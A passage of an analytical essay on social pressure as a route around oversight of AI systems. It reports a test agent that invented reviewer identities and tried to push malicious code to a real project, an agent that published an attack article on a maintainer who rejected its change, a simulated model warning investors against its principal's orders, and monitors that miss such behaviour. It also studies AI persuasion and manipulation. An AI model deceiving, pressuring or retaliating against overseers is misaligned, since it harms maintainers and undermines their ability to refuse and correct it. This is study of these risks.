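On 15 April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation warned of other attempts that looked similar. Solar Designer (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, quotes their alert. A council at OpenJS had received a series of emails under different names, with similar messages and overlapping addresses. The senders wanted the foundation to update a popular JavaScript project to fix critical vulnerabilities, but gave no specifics. They also asked to become maintainers despite having done little for the project.

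OpenJS gave none of them access. Its staff noticed the same pattern at two popular projects outside the foundation and alerted OpenJS leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

In the XZ attack, Tan had been contributing for months before anyone suggested a promotion, while these writers asked for trust first. They also wrote to a council with security policies, whose members could compare the messages and did not have to answer alone. Either difference could explain the refusal. The alert shows only that the approaches were suspicious. The foundation did not establish who the senders were or what they would have done with access. Such reports also make projects seem more resistant than they are, because clumsy attempts are the easiest to notice.

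### An AI agent with invented supporters

In the XZ case, somebody had to maintain several identities for more than two years, but in July 2026 an AI agent created its own false identities within a day or two. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the agent with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network.

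AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long sequence by one agent.

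In that sequence, the agent searched the internet for a way into the simulated network and settled on a real software project unrelated to the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that coincidences, such as matching keywords, had misled the agent. It proposed a change that contained malicious code, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had read the change and found it sound. It also wrote to the project's developers under false names. The maintainer refused the change after a member of the public had tested the code in a sealed-off environment and warned others about it.

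According to Willison (2026), the timeline in AISI's technical report covers 34.5 hours. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* compares the episode to an AI system's public attack on a developer who had rejected its code, though a person was at least partly behind that attack.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The agents had not been specifically told to leave outsiders alone, but no one had asked them to deceive anyone, and some broke the limits of the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

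Outside experts disagree about how to interpret this. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the decisions people made in setting up the test. Willison, a software developer, was likewise unsurprised that agents with no filters and no network limits attacked real targets. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, is more worried, because models from several developers have chosen routes their operators had not authorised.

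Mitchell's point explains why the agent tried to break into something, but it explains less well why the agent invented people. The exercise called for an attack on a computer network, and the agent treated a person's approval as one more obstacle. An agent doing ordinary software work also meets people who can refuse its changes, but the incident can't show whether the agent would treat them the same way without a hacking task.

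AISI said that several of the attempts came close to succeeding, with the outcome "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It found no resulting harm. It has since tightened its controls, and open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is due to review the incident. AISI was still settling the scope of that review in August, and said in an October follow-up that it was sharing the transcripts with METR.

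### Whether the agent thought the maintainer was real

The agent's written reasoning was inconsistent. In a passage quoted by iTnews, the agent judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were characters in the exercise.

To find out how Mythos 5 had reached that conclusion, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the decisive part of the episode in a simulation with no internet access. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue or, in separate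 trials, stopped to ask it about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this a likely case of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion depends on what would let the task continue. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that he must be simulated because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file, so it doesn't help distinguish a real project from a fake one. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument, all favouring the view that the maintainer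 was simulated. If the model had merely been confused, some of its mistakes should have favoured the view that he was real.

They acknowledge that this evidence comes from the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour. This hardly matters for the maintainer, because the false reviewer was equally misleading whatever the agent believed about him. It matters more for anyone who relies on monitoring an agent's reasoning, since an agent that describes its target as fictional may not look dangerous.

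The same researchers also built 100 simulated exercises to see how often eight models would attempt this kind of attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six did so in more than 8%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and influenced a simulated human reviewer in 6%. Because the humans in these exercises were simulated, the results are evidence of how often models try to manipulate a reviewer, but not of how often a real reviewer would give in.

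Even the rates of attempts are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real setting. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim to know whether this suspicion explains the drop. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical barriers, such as trouble opening an account. Most of the newer models mainly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. If Mythos 5 is typical of models that hold back for practical reasons, making accounts harder to create would protect reviewers from invented supporters.

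### What a stranger's approval is worth

The agent meant its second account to look like an independent opinion. The earlier calculation, in which a competent reader approved 90% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe ones, can show how much weight such an opinion deserves.

Now suppose that the approvals come from accounts the reviewer doesn't know. She thinks there is a 20% chance that they all belong to one person who wants the change to go through and will approve it whatever it contains. If *n* accounts approve, and she starts with even odds, the odds that the change is safe become

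(0.8 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.2)

| Unknown accounts that approve | Odds of safety if all are separate readers | Odds of safety with a 20% chance that one person runs them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

A modest suspicion removes nearly all the value of a large crowd's approval. The odds never rise above about 3.5 to 1, and they begin to fall after three or four approvals. Real readers sometimes object even to a safe change, so 20 of them would approve it unanimously only about 12% of the time. Unanimous approval from 20 strangers is therefore a reason to suspect that they are not 20 separate people.

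The calculation gives the unknown accounts too much weight, because it assumes that someone is as likely to invent supporters for a safe change as for an unsafe one. A person with an honest change has much less reason to do so. A reviewer would lose little by ignoring these accounts and reading the change herself.

Counting approvals by people with formal rights in a project avoids the problem of anonymous accounts only if those people are different individuals. A commenter on Corbet's article pointed out that a determined attacker could get around a rule requiring several reviewers by impersonating several maintainers.

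### One maintainer gave way and another refused

Collin and the maintainer in the AISI incident both faced requests made under false identities, but the requests were very different. The agent asked the maintainer to approve one change, and the change itself contained evidence against it. Anyone who suspected the code could run it somewhere safe and see what it did. Collin had to judge whether a person was trustworthy. Tan had behaved well on purpose, so all the evidence Collin had was favourable, and even a careful reading of Tan's early changes would not have revealed the plan.

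The two maintainers also stood to lose different things by refusing. The second maintainer could turn down the agent's change and lose at most a small fix. If Collin had turned down Tan's help, he would have had to deal with the backlog and the complaints alone while unwell. The fake accounts made him feel worse about a real shortage of help. An overseer in his position needs relief from the work at least as much as courage.

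The second maintainer also had support from someone else who examined the code and objected in public. The agent's fake accounts made that person doubt himself, but only until he ran the code. He and the maintainer were then looking at the same evidence, and neither had to rely on the other's word. Nobody gave Collin a comparable warning about Tan.

Time may have mattered more than any of this. Tan contributed for 14 months before receiving commit access, while the agent's campaign lasted a day and a half and relied on accounts with no history of useful work. If the agent had spent a year making good fixes under one name, the maintainer might have trusted it as Collin trusted Tan.

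Two cases can't show which of these differences was decisive, and the people involved may have had different temperaments. Nor do they show that maintainers have become harder to fool since 2022. The agent offered a bad change, which a maintainer had to recognise as bad, while the XZ attacker offered good ones for two years. That took a human attacker sustained work on XZ, but an AI agent could do such work for many projects at once, and most of its contributions would deserve approval.

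## Users and bystanders who take the AI system's side

Fake accounts pressured Lasse Collin and the maintainer in the AISI incident. In other cases, real people argue for an AI system against someone who has refused or restricted it, and most of them are sincere. Some are misinformed about the case, often because they have heard only one side. Some are attached to the system and want to keep it whatever its faults. Others have a sound complaint, such as that a company gave no warning before taking away a tool they had paid for.

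An overseer can tell these supporters apart by asking what would change their minds. A misled person should change sides on learning the facts. An attached person may know all the facts and still want the system. Someone with a sound complaint should be satisfied once the overseer fixes the problem, which may not require reversing the decision. One person can fit all three descriptions, so it is safer to assess each of their arguments separately than to assign them to one group.

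### An agent's article about a maintainer

In the four-part blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes what happened after he rejected an AI agent's proposed change to matplotlib in February 2026. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library that people download about 130 million times a month.

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act on its own for days. On 10 February it proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in a few places. The proposal, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cited tests in which the new version took 24% to 36% less time, saving seven to nine millionths of a second per call. Shambaugh had found this improvement and run the tests himself. He had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it, because the project sets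 such tasks aside to teach new programmers. Matplotlib also required a human who understood the code to vouch for every contribution, and Shambaugh closed the agent's request.

Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, records that the agent replied with the words "Judge the code, not the coder" and a link to an article on its own website. The article, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI contributors. The agent had looked up his past work and argued that he was a hypocrite because he made speed improvements himself. It speculated that he felt threatened and presented invented details as facts. It later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

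Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's article. People who had read his post or the full GitHub discussion were less likely to side with the agent.

That pattern suggests many of the agent's supporters were misled. A reader of the article alone would not learn that the project had reserved the task for beginners. But the people who shared the agent's article may have had different audiences from those who shared Shambaugh's post, and some readers might have sided with the agent whatever they read. The estimate of a quarter is also Shambaugh's own impression of comments about himself. The share of comments may differ from the share of people, and at least one commenter who supported him on his blog described itself as another OpenClaw agent.

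Careful readers could also be misled. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations Shambaugh had never written, then withdrew it and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations.

Some supporters had other reasons. Under Shambaugh's first post, one reader called the agent "a conscious mind having feelings" and compared its treatment to past discrimination. Under his second, another reader made the better point that a human beginner who had done the advertised task would also have wasted the effort and had reason to be annoyed. After further discussion, the maintainers had decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having. This is a fair criticism of how the project chose its teaching tasks, but it gives no reason to accept the code.

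The idea that an AI system deserves a defender predates these agents. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told *The Washington Post* that he believed LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, was sentient. His job had included testing it for hateful speech, so he was one of the people checking the system when he took its side. He said that LaMDA wanted researchers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, and he invited a lawyer to represent it. Google replied that its reviewers had found no support for his claim, put him on leave for breaching confidentiality, and dismissed him in July. Most researchers thought that fluent text had misled him. Whether his complaint was sound depends on a question about machine consciousness that an overseer can't settle by checking the record.

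### The effect on the decision

The agent persuaded some bystanders to take its side, but matplotlib never merged its code. The maintainers later rejected the change on its technical merits as well, so even a project that welcomed AI contributors would have had grounds to refuse it.

Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual" against him but predicted that it would work on "the right person". He had several advantages. He knew the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to fear an obsessive stranger coming to his house. He had removed his personal details from the sites of companies that sell them. He also had hours to spare that day to write his own account, which he thinks kept the agent's version from spreading further. A maintainer with a secret to hide or a job interview the next morning might well have behaved differently, and this one case can't show how many other reviewers would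 hold firm.

A record of merged code would not show all of the article's effects. Personal attacks like this would normally have led to an immediate ban, but Shambaugh said he held off to see how a new kind of situation developed, and there is no reason to doubt him. Another maintainer who had watched a routine refusal lead to a week of publicity might leave the next agent's request unanswered, or approve a small change just to avoid the trouble, and nobody could trace that approval to the article.

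### Who directed the agent

The person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In an account Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes and blog about the work, and had switched it between models from several companies. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the agent's article or reading it before it appeared, and claimed to have responded to the subsequent criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article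 appeared.

The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" for when the agent was right. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He based this partly on an activity log in which the agent worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, and published the article eight hours in. The log makes it unlikely that a person was posing as the agent, but it is much weaker evidence that the operator gave no direction, because the log would look the same if the operator had sent a one-sentence instruction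 seven hours in. Willison also thought the behaviour was plausible for an unsupervised agent, but noted that someone could easily have prompted it.

We therefore don't know who the operator is, what messages passed between operator and agent, or whether the personality file is genuine. If the operator ordered the article, they used the agent to bully a reviewer. If not, they had still, by their own account, told the agent to answer comments without asking and let it publish an article that no person had read. Either way, the bystanders who believed the article were misled.

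### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

The supporters of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had used the system themselves, so they did not need to rely on an article. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. One aim was to spare people a confusing menu of models (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

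Users objected at once, and some cancelled their subscriptions. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to restore it for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. He also admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on for work, in a post quoted by Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025).

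On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after bringing it back. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said newer models now had more personality and more settings for tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

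The 0.1% figure understates the model's following. It appears to be a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom could not select GPT-4o because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select the model. *To Vima*, which carried a *Wall Street Journal* report on the model's retirement, noted that even 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

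OpenAI gave no safety reason when it announced the retirement, but people briefed on the decision told the newspaper that officials had said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. By then a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT, at least some of which involved GPT-4o users, according to Sherwood News.

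Users protested again, and this time OpenAI did not give way. Wu's daily counts of #keep4o posts peaked around the February retirement, not in August, so the number of posts can't explain why the first protest succeeded and the second failed. In August OpenAI had surprised all its customers and was losing subscribers. By February it had given notice, most people had moved on, and the lawsuits had made the model a liability.

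### What the users wanted

The protesters had more varied reasons than the headlines about grieving users suggested. Wu collected 61,846 posts that 6,270 accounts published under the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort them. About 23,000 of the posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
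|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public values and ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could count under two reasons.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a smaller study, covers the first protest. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Some people had named their version of the model and wrote about its removal as a death. Others had built their working methods around how it behaved and lost them overnight.

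Lai also found that 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai suggests that taking the choice away turned private disappointment into collective protest. The data fit that idea, but people who already think in terms of rights may also be more likely to describe a product change as coercion.

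Neither study shows what ordinary users thought, because both covered only people who chose to post under a campaign's hashtag. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each. People whom the model had harmed, or who had never noticed it was gone, had little reason to join in.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) dismisses more of the protest than these studies justify. It draws on research into companion apps to interpret the movement as grief at a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. Grief was plainly part of it, but a designer whose method stops working has also lost something real, as has a subscriber who paid for a choice of eight models and suddenly had fewer. Daring Fireball, which had little patience for the emotional posts, agreed that paying customers could expect some notice, but not permanent access to an old model.

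A user's attachment to a model doesn't prove bad judgement. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) found such attachment unsurprising, since people form strong feelings even for cars and houses. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, a user named Estrella credited GPT-4o with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He also said that thousands of people felt they were alive because of it. If he is right about his own case, losing the model could harm him, and a company deciding whether to withdraw it should count that harm. But his testimony can't show how the benefits to people like him compare with the injuries alleged in the lawsuits.

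### Overridden oversight or good customer service

OpenAI reversed a decision under pressure when it restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT. This would be a harmful approval only if the company's own criteria had called for keeping the model out. OpenAI said it had removed the model for convenience, and companies that simplify their offerings ordinarily bring a product back when customers hate the change.

There is some evidence that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back despite safety concerns. A few days before the launch of GPT-5, the company acknowledged cases in which GPT-4o had failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a statement quoted by Willison. It also presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy reliance. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in a public post and hoped it would die soon, according to Wu. So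 people at the company knew of faults in the model it was selling again, but this does not show that they had decided it was too dangerous to offer. Nobody has published a record of anyone responsible for safety at OpenAI arguing in August that GPT-4o should stay withdrawn and being overruled because of the protest. The lawsuits might reveal one.

OpenAI's next step is also evidence against the idea that users had taken control. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. This restricted GPT-4o in the conversations where its faults mattered most. About 4,500 of the posts Wu studied were mainly about changes of this kind. Wu's history of the dispute does not record OpenAI backing down on this point before it retired GPT-4o.

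The restoration looks like a response to power as well as to reasons. GPT-4o had been the default for most people, but Altman brought it back only for paying users, who could cancel their subscriptions. A free user who relied on it for comfort had the same reason to want it back but didn't get it. The first section's test is whether the same information would have the same effect if it came from someone with no power, and here it seems clear that it would not. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that running an extra model costs money and subscribers cover the cost.

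OpenAI's promise of notice was a fair response to a sound complaint, but it also made quick withdrawal harder. If OpenAI had found a serious danger in GPT-4o that autumn, withdrawing the model immediately would have meant breaking a public promise to the users most likely to be furious about it. A promise with an exception for safety would have met the complaint and still allowed a quick withdrawal.

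### When nobody intends to get around the overseer

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern in itself. In the case of GPT-4o, no one has shown that the model was trying to save itself, and its users were trying to keep something they valued. The warning is hard to assess without defining what would count as getting around oversight, because every good product has customers who would miss it, and their loyalty is not a defect in the product.

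An overseer who keeps a dangerous system running because its users are upset has failed in the same way whether or not the system meant to upset them. The system's behaviour should therefore be judged by its effect on the overseer's decision rather than by the system's intent.

That effect counts as a route around oversight only if four conditions hold. First, someone with the power to restrict the system must have criteria that call for restricting it, or there is no oversight to get around. Second, the support must come from how the system behaves towards people. If users are angry only about short notice, they would have defended any system in its place. Third, the support must change the decision because refusing users' demands would have bad consequences for the overseer. If users point out a benefit that she had overlooked and she changes her mind, oversight has worked. Fourth, people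 must be disposed to defend the system about as strongly if it were dangerous. Users who would abandon a system on learning that it was harming others don't prevent its withdrawal, provided that someone tells them.

| Condition | Matplotlib | GPT-4o in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's criteria call for restriction | Yes | No published evidence |
| The system's behaviour creates the support | Yes, through the article | Partly; lost tools and short notice also mattered |
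| The support changes the decision | No | Yes |
| It works by making refusal costly | It raised the cost, without success | Partly; users also had good reasons |
| Supporters would defend a harmful system as strongly | Doubtful for those who were misled | Plausible for the most attached |

Neither case meets all the conditions, but GPT-4o comes worryingly close, mainly because of the last one. Its admirers said that it was uniquely able to validate their feelings, while victims' lawyers alleged that it put engagement ahead of safety. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it was too flattering and agreeable. If the same agreeableness that endangers a few users wins the devotion of many others, a model may have the most defenders when there is the most reason to restrict it.

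A developer could end up with more warm models in use without anyone wanting that. Suppose it releases 100 warm models and 100 plain ones, and ten of each turn out to have a serious fault. It withdraws nine of the faulty plain models but only six of the faulty warm ones, because users protest. Four of the five faulty models left in use are then warm. These invented numbers assume that warm models are no more likely to be faulty. If warmth itself causes some of the faults, the imbalance would be worse.

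It also becomes harder to call the effect unintended once the developer knows about it. OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT when it joined researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people for a month, according to a *New York Times* account carried by MIT Media Lab. In August 2025 Altman wrote that the company had been tracking attachment closely for about a year. A developer that knows about this attachment may have good reasons to make its next model warmer, as OpenAI did in response to the protest. But it should expect people to object to losing that model too, and it has to decide before the release how it would withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

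## The argument that social pressure can defeat oversight

The matplotlib and GPT-4o cases can't settle whether social pressure will get dangerous actions approved, but there is a general argument that it will:

1. Some harmful actions go ahead unless a particular person refuses them.
2. Pressure from third parties makes that person more likely to approve.
3. An AI system, or people who want it to act, can create this pressure.
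4. They can try many times, or pick the overseer who is most likely to give way.

Therefore, social pressure will lead overseers to approve some harmful actions.

In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI systems used inside the companies that develop them. They expect that a system with goals contrary to its developer's would try to manipulate employees, would probably succeed unless the company took new precautions, and could do catastrophic harm. They are mainly concerned with a system that influences employees directly, whereas the argument above also involves pressure from third parties.

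A single harmful approval anywhere would make the conclusion true. But a hospital or software company needs to know how often its own overseers will give in to pressure, which depends on how strongly each premise holds there.

### Safeguards behind the overseer

Other safeguards may catch an action that an overseer wrongly approves, as when an outside developer found the XZ backdoor. If an organisation has good safeguards, an overseer who gives in to social pressure does little damage.

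The AISI incident shows how much such safeguards can depend on luck. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice it until 28 July, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. They noticed only because an agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Nobody had built live monitoring for the test. If the maintainer had already accepted malicious code into the project, stopping the agent would not have removed it.

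Safeguards after approval work best for actions that people can undo, such as a bad change to a project. They can't make customers' records private again once strangers have copied them. Many safeguards also depend on another person. If a manager can grant exceptions to an automatic filter, the manager becomes the overseer, and others can pressure the manager instead. The first premise is therefore true of some actions in most organisations, though careful design can keep their number small.

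### Whether training protects an overseer

Social pressure may affect trained professionals less than Milgram's and Asch's results suggest, especially those who can check an action against a clear standard, as Boeing's certifiers could.

The argument holds even if most overseers resist the pressure, however. Suppose a trained overseer wrongly approves 1% of dangerous actions when nobody presses her and 2% when somebody does. She resists far better than Milgram's participants did, but pressure still doubles the share of dangerous actions she approves. The experiments on auditors suggest that training doesn't eliminate the effect, but we can't use them to estimate its size for people who oversee AI systems.

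Pressure can also backfire. A reviewer who gets three impatient messages about a small change may wonder what is wrong with it and read it again. The article attacking Shambaugh probably drew more attention to the agent's code than a polite request would have. If enough overseers react this way, pressure could lower the approval rate. The experiments on obedience and conformity suggest otherwise, but most of their participants had little reason to suspect that anyone was trying to trick them.

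### AI systems as persuaders

People who want an approval can create pressure, as managers at naviHealth reportedly did, but it is less obvious that an AI system can. It could invent third parties, as the agent in the AISI incident did, or get real people to press the overseer. To get real people to do this, it would have to gain their support and then persuade them to act.

AI systems are good at persuading people. Experiments from 2025 found that they could persuade voters, mainly by presenting facts and evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again.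 The researchers compared these changes with those of a control group, who had chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second attempt after practising against the AI system that had beaten them.

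| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | Further change produced by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' lead seems to have come from the volume of information they delivered. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI system posing as a colleague would have to accept the same limits, because no colleague types 300 words in a second. It could still argue about as well as a coached champion, which few real colleagues can do.

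Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, 2,782 rated their views again. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But an overseer often has to decide within hours, so even a brief change of mind could be enough to affect the decision.

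In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, compared with 6.6 pence more for those who had talked to a professional canvasser. The AI system could therefore get people to act as well as change their opinions, at least when acting cost them no more than £1.

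Changing opinions and prompting action may require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI systems tried to get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. An AI system might therefore most easily recruit people who already like it, such as the most attached users of GPT-4o.

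Signing a petition takes a minute and annoys nobody. The same researchers also tested something that took more effort, letting participants raise money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. Talking to an AI system added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out one of the eight petitions. Pressing a colleague to approve something is harder still, because it uses up goodwill and the person who does it may get some of the blame if things go wrong.

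None of these experiments measured whether an AI system could get someone to pressure a colleague. To test this directly, researchers could give pairs of colleagues a task in which one of them must approve the system's actions. After that person refused an action, the system would talk to the other colleague, and the researchers would count how often the other colleague then asked the first to reconsider.

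*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of tactics closer to social pressure, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer participants toward a position on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. In another, they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided arguments on cards.

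In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the researchers asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when they didn't. Yet the extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what participants believed or did. Participants changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. This fits the idea that pressure can backfire, but the model may also have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The study is stronger evidence that a model will use manipulative tactics without instructions than that the tactics work.

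### How often models have tried this

Very few published cases describe an AI system using third parties, real or invented, to pressure an overseer without being told to. AISI's account describes one campaign with fake identities in 43 runs of Mythos 5. If the runs were independent, a standard calculation would put the true rate under those conditions between less than 0.1% and about 12%. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The article about Shambaugh may be a second case, depending on what the operator told the agent.

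*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes related behaviour in a simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional company founder when it found that he was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. It told the lawyer who was closing down the company. The founder ordered it to stop taking actions, but it later warned his investors too. The model involved outsiders against the wishes of the person it worked for, without anyone suggesting it. This was not pressure toward a harmful approval, however, because the warning was justified and the founder was not refusing a harmful action.

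The small number of cases may mean that models rarely try this, or that few people have looked. After the incident, AISI went back through about 40,000 old transcripts for signs of similar behaviour, according to iTnews. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search of about 481 million transcripts, including records of tests and training. It found four cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and nothing else as serious.

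But Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and closely reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that this search flagged. A transcript in which a model urged one employee to pressure another might well have contained no such signs, in which case the search would have dropped it. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had also missed one of the four cases.

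Even monitoring aimed at harmful behaviour can miss it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Nobody can yet reliably say how often attempts occur in ordinary use.

### Repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for a programmer who asks one reviewer after another also applies to repeated attempts on the same overseer. If she approves a dangerous action with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

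1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.05 and *n* is 20, the chance that she refuses every time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. She therefore has about a 64% chance of approving at least once, even though she refuses 19 times out of 20 on average.

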